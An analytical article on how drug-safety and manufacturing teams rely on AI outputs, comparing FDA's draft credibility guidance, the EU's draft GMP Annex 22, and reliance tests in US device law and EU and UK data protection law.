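Suppose a drug-safety team screens 10,000 journal articles, of which 100 describe a side effect of its product. The AI passes on 400 articles, including 90 of the relevant ones. The team reads the 400 and finds that 90 are relevant, a precision of 22.5 per cent. It cannot tell that recall is 90 per cent, because the ten missed articles are among the 9,600 that nobody opened. Even a random sample of 300 of those would contain none of the ten nearly three-quarters of the time.

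CIOMS describes a real case in which one tool has both supporting and indirect influence. A regulator holds more than 28 million side-effect reports on drugs and biological products and receives about 8,000 new ones a day. CIOMS does not name the regulator, but the research it cites concerns FDA's database. Several reports may describe the same event in the same patient, such as when a doctor and a company both report it. These duplicates can make a link between a drug and a reaction look stronger or weaker than it is.

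The software first filters out pairs of reports that have too little in common. It then scores the similarity of the remaining pairs, using both the coded data and the free text. Pairs that score above a set threshold form groups of likely duplicates. In each group, the software picks the report that best represents the case and flags the others as duplicates.

The flagged reports then have two uses. When safety reviewers study a series of cases, they can open a group in a separate tool, compare the reports and change the representative one, so the software can have a supporting influence. Data mining, in which statistical programs search the whole database for drugs and reactions that occur together unusually often, excludes the flagged reports from the calculation. CIOMS acknowledges that people cannot review and confirm the software's output in this second use. The software thus has a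 direct influence on which reports count, and an indirect influence on any safety assessment that starts from the resulting statistics.

CIOMS acknowledges that the regulator had no solid quality assurance plan for the tool's routine use, and that nobody had yet investigated how removing the duplicates affects data mining and the discovery of safety problems. The regulator planned periodic audits, possibly using the smaller sets of cases that reviewers examine anyway. CIOMS's conclusion that human control "eliminates any risks" in the case series is less convincing. Reviewers can correct a group that the software has formed, but two duplicates that it failed to group will look like two patients unless someone happens to notice the resemblance.

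An early study of the matching algorithm shows that reviewers may learn little about its performance from the errors they can see. On vaccine reports, the algorithm found 77 per cent of the known duplicate pairs with 95 per cent precision. On reports about biological products, it found only 13 per cent, with 100 per cent precision. A reviewer who saw only the flagged pairs would have found no mistakes in the second set and might have thought the algorithm worked better there, although it had missed seven out of eight duplicates. Later versions performed much better, and the regulator approved the tool only after it had outperformed the existing methods on 2,300 reports labelled by medical reviewers.

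Randomly checking the pairs of reports that duplicate-detection software did not flag is hardly feasible. CIOMS calculates that if one report in ten had a duplicate in a database of a million reports, about one in ten million randomly chosen pairs would be duplicates. The choice of threshold also depends on the workflow, so the same model may need different thresholds for different uses. CIOMS suggests that an organisation may flag more pairs if a person will review each one, but should be more cautious if the software removes reports automatically.

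### Triage, ranking and summaries

Triage divides cases into those that get attention and those that get little or none. Ballerini gives the hypothetical example of a tool that processes clearly non-serious side effects in a trial with minimal oversight and escalates ambiguous reports to an expert. This sensibly directs experts to the cases where the AI is unsure, but escalation depends on the AI's own confidence, so a serious reaction that it confidently classes as non-serious stays with the routine cases. If a firm finds that a tool is missing serious cases, CIOMS suggests reviewing every case it classed as non-serious until the firm has understood and fixed the problem. The cases that triage had left out then get attention, but most of the time saved is lost.

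The risk does not depend on how advanced the tool is. Meckstroth points out that a language model that reformats an approved document may carry less risk than a conventional algorithm that determines which safety cases get expedited review. The algorithm writes nothing and recommends no outcome, but a case it leaves in the ordinary queue may reach an assessor too late.

Ranking has a weaker influence than triage because every item stays on the list. If reviewers finish the list in time, the AI affects only the order of review. But if they regularly run out of time at item 200, the ranking in practice excludes the remaining items, even though no procedure calls for this. A firm can tell which is happening by checking where reviewers stop.

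A summary includes only part of a document. Links from each sentence to its source help the reader verify what the summary contains, but they do not show what the model left out. Search tools have the same weakness on a larger scale because they can miss whole documents. One organisation in CIOMS's working group has built a language model tool that searches and summarises hundreds of thousands of safety documents. Its users checked that the results were relevant and the summaries accurate, but did not collect formal metrics. Such checks are useful, but they reveal little about relevant documents that the search missed. Finding those would require testing the tool on questions for which all the relevant documents are already known.

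### Review by exception in batch release

In review by exception, software checks the electronic batch record and the reviewer reads only the entries it marks as out of line. If the software uses fixed limits, the firm can list and test every rule, and the reviewer knows what an unmarked entry means, for example that the pressure never fell below a stated value. If an AI selects the entries that look unusual, nobody can list in advance what it will leave unmarked.

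In the flags-only workflow for deviations, an unflagged deviation closes without any human decision, but in batch release a person still signs for the whole batch, including the entries they have not read. The absence of a mark is one of the grounds for that person's decision, so the AI influences it indirectly.

The working test gives the same result. If the AI had failed to mark the pressure drop in the filling room, the reviewer would have held the batch only if they had learned of the event another way, such as from a deviation report or microbial growth in the room's air samples. Checking each marked entry against the original log, however thoroughly, would not have helped. In the United States, the firm would also have to show that reading only the exceptions satisfies the quality unit's duty to review all of a batch's records. To show this, it would rely largely on evidence that the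 software marks what it should.

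## How US and EU drafts tie testing to reliance

A firm that wants to use AI in a GxP decision must decide how much to test the model. In 2025, US and European regulators each proposed basing the amount of testing partly on what else the decision rests on. FDA would have companies weigh the AI's output against the other evidence for the decision. The European draft would let a firm test some models less if it monitors the people who use the output. Both proposals were still drafts in early December 2026.

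### The scope of FDA's draft

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance on AI models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a medicine. These decisions include FDA's own rulings, such as whether to approve a drug, and also what companies do to comply with its rules, for which FDA gives good manufacturing practice as an example. The draft therefore covers a manufacturer's decision to release a batch and, most likely, its decision on how to classify a deviation.

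The draft does not cover drug discovery, the search for new compounds. It also exempts AI that only makes a company more efficient, for instance by organising internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a submission to the regulator. This exemption applies only if the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The deviation classifier in the sterile plant saves time in an internal workflow, but the plant could not rely on the exemption because wrongly classifying a deviation as "minor" can affect the quality of a batch.

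FDA does not ask companies to show that a model is valid in general. It asks for credibility, meaning trust in the model's performance in a particular context of use, backed by evidence. The context of use is the specific role and scope of the model in answering a stated question. A model might be credible for suggesting a class to a reviewer and not credible for closing deviations by itself. FDA took the main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices, and arranged the work in seven steps:

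1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The risk assessment in step 3 determines how demanding the later steps are. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for full details of its design, training data and test results, and expects stricter pass marks. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little. In either case, the company should test the model on data not used to build it. FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it beforehand. Drug-safety departments generally keep such documentation themselves and show it on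 request, for example during an inspection.

### Model influence and decision consequence

Model risk, as FDA uses the term, is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It depends on how the model is used, so the same software can carry a high risk in one workflow and a low risk in another. FDA assesses model risk by combining model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the AI evidence relative to the other evidence used to answer the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, including its severity and probability. The company rates the two factors independently, and model risk rises with either.

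Companies should rate the decision consequence regardless of how they use the model. Adding a laboratory test can lower the model's influence, but a wrong decision would be just as harmful.

In the first of FDA's two hypothetical examples, a company is developing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. For a new trial, the company proposes using an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants rated low risk would go home after the dose. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone determines who goes home. The decision consequence is also high because a participant wrongly rated low risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore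 high.

In the other example, a manufacturer fills vials with Drug B, an injectable medicine, and wants an AI system to check the fill level in images of every vial. Too little liquid could prevent staff from withdrawing the labelled amount, or lead them to combine several vials for one dose, and either could cause a medication error. FDA therefore rates the decision consequence as high. Because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch before release, FDA considers the model's influence low, which makes the model risk medium.

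| | Trial of Drug A | Filling of Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants are at low risk and do not need monitoring in hospital? | Do the vials meet the fill volume specification? |
| Other evidence | None | Measured volumes in a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The examples stop at step 3, but under step 7, a company whose evidence for a model is too weak for the risk can test more rigorously, add development data, introduce other controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the context of use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other types of evidence. For example, the sponsor of the Drug A trial might have a doctor assess each participant without seeing the AI's rating, and send home only those whom both rated low risk. A wrong rating from the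 model could then do harm only if the doctor made the same mistake. The model would be no more accurate, but the sponsor would have a reasonable case for rating the model's risk lower.

Model influence is close to reliance, but the two can differ. Reliance concerns what would happen if the AI's output were wrong, while model influence concerns how the AI's evidence compares with the other evidence. In the sterile plant, the pressure log would settle whether a deviation is "major", but a reviewer who signs without opening it relies on the AI. Under FDA's wording, the log should not lower the model's influence, because only evidence that people use to answer the question counts. A firm that counts every record the reviewer could have opened will rate the influence too low.

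FDA gives little guidance on how to find out what reviewers use. It says that if the context of use includes a human in the loop, the company should evaluate the performance of the "human-AI team", not just the model. This is sensible, but FDA covers it in one sentence, and neither of its examples illustrates it. In the trial example, nobody checks the model, and in the vial plant example, the check is a physical measurement. FDA has no worked example of a person reading an AI proposal and signing it, although much of the AI in quality and safety departments is used this way.

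### What the batch sample verifies

FDA's low rating for model influence in the vial example depends on how well the sample can detect defects, but FDA gives no sample size or defect rate. The following analysis is not FDA's, and its figures are only illustrative.

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the vials in a batch are out of specification, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials chosen at random. The chance that all 50 are within the limits is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 78 per cent. The sample therefore contains at least one bad vial only about 22 per cent of the time. Larger faults are much easier to find:

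| Share of vials out of specification | Chance that a sample of 50 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% |

The sample will almost certainly reveal a drifting pump that underfills a fifth of the batch, but it could easily miss a filling needle that blocks occasionally. If 0.5 per cent of vials were bad, the manufacturer would have to measure about 600 from every batch to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad vial.

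The sample is even less useful for checking whether the AI works. Suppose the batch has 20,000 vials, of which 100 are bad. If the AI removes 90 of the bad vials, ten are left, and a sample of 50 from the accepted vials will be clean about 97.5 per cent of the time. If the AI accepts every vial, the sample will still be clean about 78 per cent of the time. A clean sample is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence that the AI works.

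The manufacturer measures 50 of the 20,000 vials. This sample shows that the filling process was broadly on target for the batch, but the AI's assessment is the only evidence about each of the other 19,950 vials. FDA's question, whether the vials meet the specification, could refer to the batch as a whole or to each vial. Low influence is a fair rating if it refers to the batch, but if it refers to each vial, the model's influence is high for nearly all of them, and the model risk should be high as well.

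FDA's rating should take into account what the AI replaces, which FDA's definition of model influence does not include. There is a good case for the rating if the manufacturer used to release batches based on the sample alone. The AI can then only improve matters, since any bad vial it misses would have been released anyway. But FDA describes the AI as a way to enhance the performance of a visual analysis system, which suggests that some inspection of the vials already takes place. If the manufacturer drops an older check on every vial because it now has the AI, patients depend on the AI to catch whatever that check used to catch.

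The manufacturer would have to check the AI's verdicts against measured volumes, vial by vial. The test set would need many vials near and beyond the limits, probably including some that staff had deliberately underfilled. This is ordinary model testing, and a lower risk rating is a reason to do less of it. The sterile plant could make a similar mistake if it tested its deviation classifier lightly because finished batches keep passing their sterility tests. Those tests assess the batch, which can pass even when the AI has misclassified a deviation.

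### Europe's draft Annex 22

In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, the association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI to their guides on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S's *Annex 22* is six pages long and would supplement Annex 11 on computerised systems. According to Drapeau's opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026), EMA's group of inspectors wrote the annex with PIC/S, and FDA and MHRA took part as observers. Drapeau says the annex would also matter outside Europe, because manufacturers that export to the EU must meet EU GMP standards wherever they operate. The annex covers only manufacturing, so it would not apply to a trial like Drug A's.

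The draft applies to AI models in critical applications, which it describes as those with "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". It gives predicting or classifying data as an example. The glossary defines neither "critical" nor "direct impact", although the whole scope depends on them. Direct impact here differs from direct influence, because the draft also includes rules for models that give input to a person's decision. A deviation classifier could therefore have a direct impact on product quality even if a reviewer signs every proposal.

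PIC/S also limits the kinds of model that firms may use in critical applications. The model must have learned from data, must be static (it does not keep learning while in use) and must be deterministic (the same input always yields the same output). Adaptive or non-deterministic models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft explicitly applies this restriction to generative AI and large language models. Firms may use these in non-critical applications if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for making sure that the output suits its intended use, an arrangement the draft calls human-in-the-loop.

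This would be a serious problem for the sterile plant if its classifier is a language model, as the written rationales suggest. A wrong classification can lead to the release of contaminated vials, so the task looks critical. On a plain reading of the draft, the plant could not use the classifier for this task, however accurate the model or careful the reviewer. Turning off randomness in the model's output might make its answers repeatable, but would probably not help, because the draft rules out language models as such. The plant could instead train a conventional classifier on its old deviation reports and freeze it.

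Testing for such a classifier would be fairly strict. A subject expert has to describe the inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and set the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The test data should cover every relevant subgroup, such as different sites or types of defect, with enough cases in each for reliable statistics. Developers must not have seen the test data. The firm should also review which input features led to the model's classifications, and consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

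Clause 4.3 also requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A plant can show this only if it knows how often its own staff misclassify deviations. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating.

### Monitoring the reviewer in place of testing the model

Two clauses of the draft cover operators who use a model's output to make a decision. Under clause 3.3, a firm that has put less effort into testing the model should include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the firm should also keep records of the human review. Staff may have to review or test every output according to a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and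 how well the firm has tested the model.

Drapeau describes this as an inverse relationship, in which less assurance about the model requires more assurance about the people. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari calls it a trade. Bhandari considers assurance about people harder to provide, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

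The EU draft's use of human review resembles FDA's reduction of model influence, since in both drafts a firm may do less testing if the decision does not rest on the model alone. But a reviewer who reads the AI's proposal before judging may well be influenced by it, whereas the measured volume of a vial does not depend on what the AI concluded. Human review is therefore a less certain substitute for testing than FDA's batch sample would be if the sample were large enough.

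The requirement to monitor operators is meant to make up for this, and it improves on rules that require only a signature. But the wording is still loose, since an operator who accepts every proposal without reading it performs with perfect consistency. PIC/S suggests specific measures for the model, such as sensitivity, the share of true defects that it finds. It has no equivalent list for the operator, so a firm could technically comply with training records and a count of completed reviews. The firm would learn more by measuring how often operators correct a wrong proposal.

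Bhandari describes a case much like that of the sterile plant. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read descriptions of deviations, asked the person reporting them a few questions and proposed a risk class. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable individually. During a periodic review, the company compared the results by site and noticed that one site had only low or medium ratings. That site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. When a description lacked words the tool recognized, such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation low or medium, and some of these deviations should have been rated high.

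This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client and gives no figures, but it suggests that even a review of every output, the strictest option in clause 10.5, can miss an error that appears only when someone compares a few hundred outputs. Reviewers at the company had approved every wrong classification. A proper test on packaging deviations would probably have revealed the problem before the tool was in use, since the draft names geographical site as a possible subgroup for testing. A firm that used clauses 3.3 and 10.5 to reduce its testing could have left out this test.

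Human review is therefore a better substitute for some tests than for others. A reviewer can notice that a summary gives the wrong room if the original report is on the same screen, but nobody can tell from a single proposal that the model underrates a whole site. Other clauses in the draft would help with this, because they call for firms to regularly monitor the model's performance and check that its inputs still resemble those it was built for. The company in Bhandari's account now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

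### Whether human review can make a use non-critical

A firm that wants to keep its language model could also argue that the use is non-critical, because a reviewer decides every class and the model therefore has no direct impact on product quality. Under the draft annex, language models are acceptable in non-critical uses if qualified staff take responsibility for the output. The firm could then say it meets this condition because its reviewer is qualified and signs.

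The argument is circular, or close to it. The firm cites the review both as its reason for calling the use non-critical and as the safeguard that non-critical uses require. It never has to show that reviewers catch the model's errors. If they sign whatever the model proposes, the model determines the classes in practice, and the use has the impact that the firm denied.

The draft gives grounds for rejecting this reading. The annex covers critical applications, and clause 3.3 deals with models that give input to a human decision. If a human decision always made a use non-critical, the clause would apply to almost nothing. It makes more sense to judge criticality by the task. By that standard, classifying deviations in a sterile plant is critical no matter who signs off. But the drafters never state this. In the scope section, they also use "human-in-the-loop" only for non-critical uses, and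 ECA Academy's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains the term in that context. A reader could easily conclude that the presence of a reviewer separates non-critical uses from critical ones.

FDA's scheme leaves less room to justify reduced testing by adding a reviewer, because the company must rate the consequence of a decision without regard to how it uses the model. Classifying deviations is just as important with a reviewer as without one. A milder version of the problem can still arise with model influence, if the company assumes that the reviewer is an effective check, lowers the influence rating, and then does less of the testing that might have shown the assumption to be false.

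Manufacturers could reply that all layered controls work this way. They often treat a fault at one step as less serious because a later step would detect it, and FDA notes that some risk management tools consider detectability. The reply is sound if the firm knows how well the later step detects faults and if that step does not depend on the earlier one. Laboratory methods usually come with performance data. Few firms have such data on how well reviewers detect faults in AI proposals, and the proposal itself may affect what the reviewer notices.

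A firm could avoid this circularity by testing its reviewers before it classifies the use. If they corrected nearly all the plausible errors the model made in realistic conditions, the firm could cite the result as a reason to expect little impact from a wrong output. The claim would hold only for that model, that procedure and roughly that workload, and the firm would have to check it again if any of them changed.

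### The dispute over generative AI

The consultation on draft Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. Paris reports that one of the most significant themes was opposition to a categorical ban on technologies such as language models. Many respondents preferred an approach based on how critical the use is, what the firm intends the model to do, and what controls and oversight are in place.

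Industry associations repeated the point at a meeting with regulators in February. According to the meeting notes (EMA, 2026), they wanted more flexibility in manufacturing, including the option to use language models in critical applications within a robust risk-based framework. They also asked for rules that distinguish between high and low risks and take account of smaller companies, and for practical material such as templates, checklists and examples of acceptable evidence. At another meeting in June, industry representatives again called for practical and proportionate guidance, this time for clinical development (EMA, 2026).

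Industry's best argument is that repeatability is a poor measure of reliability. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate processes that vary by nature, such as tests of a medicine's potency on living cells, by defining acceptable performance and monitoring it. People vary even more, and GMP handles this with procedures, qualifications and supervision. A deterministic model can also be wrong in the same way every time. If Bhandari's classifier had given different answers on different days, someone might have noticed the problem sooner.

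Drapeau nevertheless accepts that language models are harder to assure than other variable processes, and gives four reasons that correspond to controls in the draft. A firm that buys a model cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. When asked to explain an answer, the model generates a plausible account that may not describe how it produced the answer. The probability a model assigns to its words does not measure how likely they are to be true, so a confidence threshold may not work. A supplier that hosts the model can change it without the firm's knowledge. The trade-off in clauses 3.3 and 10.5 would then place most of the burden on the reviewer. Reviewers see only the finished text, and Drapeau considers it harder to qualify them for this than to qualify operators for most of their current tasks. The problem is made worse by automation bias, the tendency to accept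 a machine's output instead of checking it.

EMA followed the ban with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors, could make generative AI acceptable in manufacturing. Experts presented in an open session on the first day, and the group drafting the annex reviewed their contributions in private on the second. Industry was well represented in the open session. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a lead speaker from one of three industry or professional associations for each of the six topics, including human oversight and accountability.

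The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the web page for the workshop, indicate what worries the regulators. They asked how much human oversight a firm still needs once it has guardrails, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. They asked how a firm would manage uses where deficiencies are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. They requested evidence that guardrails work, such as stress tests and failure analyses, and asked how guardrails would remain effective after the model changes. They also asked whether any critical decisions are unsuitable for AI use because no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient.

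The main disagreement is whether the rules should be fully risk-based or include a few firm limits. Under a fully risk-based rule, every use would be acceptable in principle if the firm had enough evidence and controls. Regulators may prefer some firm limits, partly because an inspector can check whether a plant uses a language model much more easily than whether its reviewers are effective. Such limits also protect patients while the evidence on guardrails is thin. But they may rule out a well-tested language model and allow a poorly tested classifier whose reviewers approve everything.

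EMA has urged caution about AI for some years. Citeline's *AI Complexity Not A ‘Free Pass’ To Dodge Regulatory Standards, EMA Warns* reports on an earlier workshop, held while the agency was still considering how to regulate AI. Speakers there stressed that companies would have to show that they met regulatory standards and that their data were not "completely made up". Citeline's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments* covers the reflection paper that EMA finalised in 2024, which sets out its general thinking on AI in the development, authorisation and later monitoring of medicines. Regulators at the February 2026 meeting took no position on industry's requests. They warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that sponsors and applicants remain responsible for complying.

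In the United States, the dispute is about how much human review AI output needs. FDA's acting drug centre director, Michael Davis, has said that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any output of an AI agent before the firm acts on it, and that over-reliance on AI in place of human judgement would count as a GMP violation. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes these remarks and raises the question of whether a firm may review less as it shows that its tool is reliable. Without an answer, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they could be held responsible for a violation.

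The question is hard to answer from the credibility draft, which explains how other evidence can reduce the testing a model needs but not how a well-tested model might reduce human review. The two statements are compatible if "review" can mean different levels of checking. A firm could require a person to approve every output, but fully check against the source evidence only the outputs where an error would matter most. FDA has not confirmed that this would be enough.

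### Where the drafts stood in December 2026

FDA and EMA have agreed on general principles faster than on detailed rules. In January 2026 they published ten voluntary guiding principles for AI in drug development. The headings in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include "human-centric by design", "clear context of use" and "risk-based performance assessment". Two of these closely match FDA's credibility draft. The principles do not settle whether a firm may test a model less because a person reviews its output. The agencies are also working on a joint glossary of AI terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026.

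FDA's credibility guidance appears to remain a draft almost two years after its publication. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, from FDA's drug centre, lists it as a 2025 draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Since an executive order in September, federal agencies have been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and FDA (2026) now groups its AI documents under the new name, so anyone searching for the guidance may need to use that term.

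Annex 22 may be closer to completion. The drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, and EMA told industry in February that it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. But ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* notes that the inspectors aim only to hand over a final text by then, which the Commission must still adopt and publish. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online described the annex as still a consultation draft, and there has been no public sign of a final version since.

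The published position still bars generative AI from critical uses, although GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* notes that EMA is reassessing this. A plant choosing a deviation classifier now cannot know whether the final annex will allow a language model for that task. It can be more confident that it will need to describe what the reviewer does and record how well they do it, since the 2025 draft calls for both wherever a firm tests a model less because a person makes the decision.

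Trial sponsors and drug-safety departments in Europe will wait longer for their own guidance. EMA plans to complete guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027 and to consult on a set of questions and answers for drug safety in spring 2027. A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would require EMA to write AI guidance for most stages of a medicine's life, including manufacturing.

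## Tests of reliance in medical-device, data-protection and AI law

The drafts for medicines let firms test a model less when a decision does not rest on its output alone, but they do not explain how to tell when a person has in effect left the decision to the model. Legislators, regulators and judges have had to make that distinction in other fields. In US device law, it helps determine whether software for doctors needs FDA oversight. In EU and UK data protection law, it determines whether people have special rights concerning a decision about them, and in the EU's AI Act it can affect whether a system counts as high-risk. None of these laws governs how the sterile plant classifies deviations, but each treats reliance differently.

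### US device law: what the professional could check

Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can be a medical device under US law. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software. The exemption, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, has four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
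2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, the intent being that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

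FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency reads these criteria. The first two concern the type of data. For example, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device even if it explains its output well. Software for patients or caregivers fails the third criterion, as does software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

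Criterion 4 is the test of reliance. FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant patient facts and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers may choose another approach if it enables the same review, and some may need usability tests to find out whether it does.

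FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. A doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to read the relevant studies, even if the software displays them. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet Criterion 4, because urgency increases automation bias. This bias includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

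Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor sees. In both, the software uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, and produces a prioritised list of authorised treatments. Neither use is urgent, and FDA assumes the doctors have the time and training to assess the studies.

The first program ranks cancer drugs. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, explains the ranking and shows which studies best match the patient. It also displays the warnings and contraindications from each drug's labelling. FDA considers it exempt. The second program ranks treatments for depression but does not make the full reports available, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings. FDA considers it a device because a doctor cannot independently review the basis for the list.

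The two programs could be equally accurate. The main weakness of this test is that it treats a doctor's opportunity to check a recommendation as if the doctor had checked it. A doctor could accept the first drug on the cancer list without opening any of the studies, and the software would still be exempt, because Congress tied the exemption to the software's purpose and not to what doctors do with it.

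Congress allowed FDA to bring an exempt function back under device rules if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. FDA must first publish a proposed order and take comments. It must also consider, among other things, whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. This factor is closer to actual working conditions, but it still concerns whether professionals can review the basis, not whether they do.

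The statute's phrase "independently review" also sets a lower standard than independent review in the GxP sense, where the reviewer forms a judgement from the source evidence. Under the statute, the doctor may see the recommendation first and then inspect the reasons for it, partly through summaries that the software supplies.

### How FDA's reading changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA issued the current edition of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The 2022 edition was stricter in several respects.

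| Issue | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single, specific recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails Criterion 3 | FDA would not enforce device rules for one example, a prediction of future cardiovascular events, but would if it covered the next 24 hours |
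| Urgent decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Mainly a reason for failing Criterion 3 | A reason for failing Criterion 4 |

FDA's revised guidance changes less for urgent decisions than it may appear to. The 2022 edition already included a version of the time limit under both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes FDA as removing the limit from Criterion 3 and adding it to Criterion 4. National Law Review warns that FDA could consider many health care settings "time-critical", so software for them is still more likely to count as a device.

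FDA's new treatment of single recommendations matters more. In 2022 FDA warned that users are more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to weigh a list of options. Its 2026 discussion of automation bias omits this warning and concentrates on time pressure. The deviation classifier proposes only one class, which would have counted against it under the 2022 reasoning, whereas its assessment would now depend mostly on the basis for the proposed class.

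The classifier would still do badly because FDA wants recommendations to rest on inputs that do not omit material information, and its report identifies the room only by number. If the plant showed the room type and the pressure log beside each proposal, the screen would probably meet the standard, whether or not reviewers looked at that information.

FDA's device centre is considering a different approach for generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a paper from August that rates risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. FDA's draft for medicines similarly pairs model influence with decision consequence. The centre is seeking comments on the approach and has not committed to it.

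### EU data protection: what the decision-maker does

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that way out in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind it and to have data erased. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision,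 even though a bank decided on the loan.

The Court held that the credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments in the judgment. The first is that, according to the German court, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The second is that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not owe them this information and the bank would generally not have it.

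The ruling therefore requires the agency that supplies the score, and not just the lender, to comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that human involvement did not take the scores outside Article 22, because the people involved followed them for almost all credit decisions.

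This is a better test of reliance than the American one in that it depends on conduct, but it is hard to apply to other cases. The Court took the German court's finding as given and set no threshold for "almost all" or "strongly". Frequent agreement also does not prove reliance. If a deviation classifier is right 98 per cent of the time and reviewers catch every error, they will still sign its proposal in 98 per cent of cases, and the agreement rate alone would barely distinguish them from reviewers who sign everything.

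The SCHUFA finding also concerned only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still carefully examine applicants with high scores. Reviewers in the sterile plant could similarly recheck every "critical" and accept every "minor" without checking it. An average across all classes would hide this difference, so a firm that borrows the test should apply it to each class separately.

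### The UK: whether the human involvement is meaningful

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. An organisation whose reviewers are not meaningfully involved can often still automate the decision, but must then provide the safeguards.

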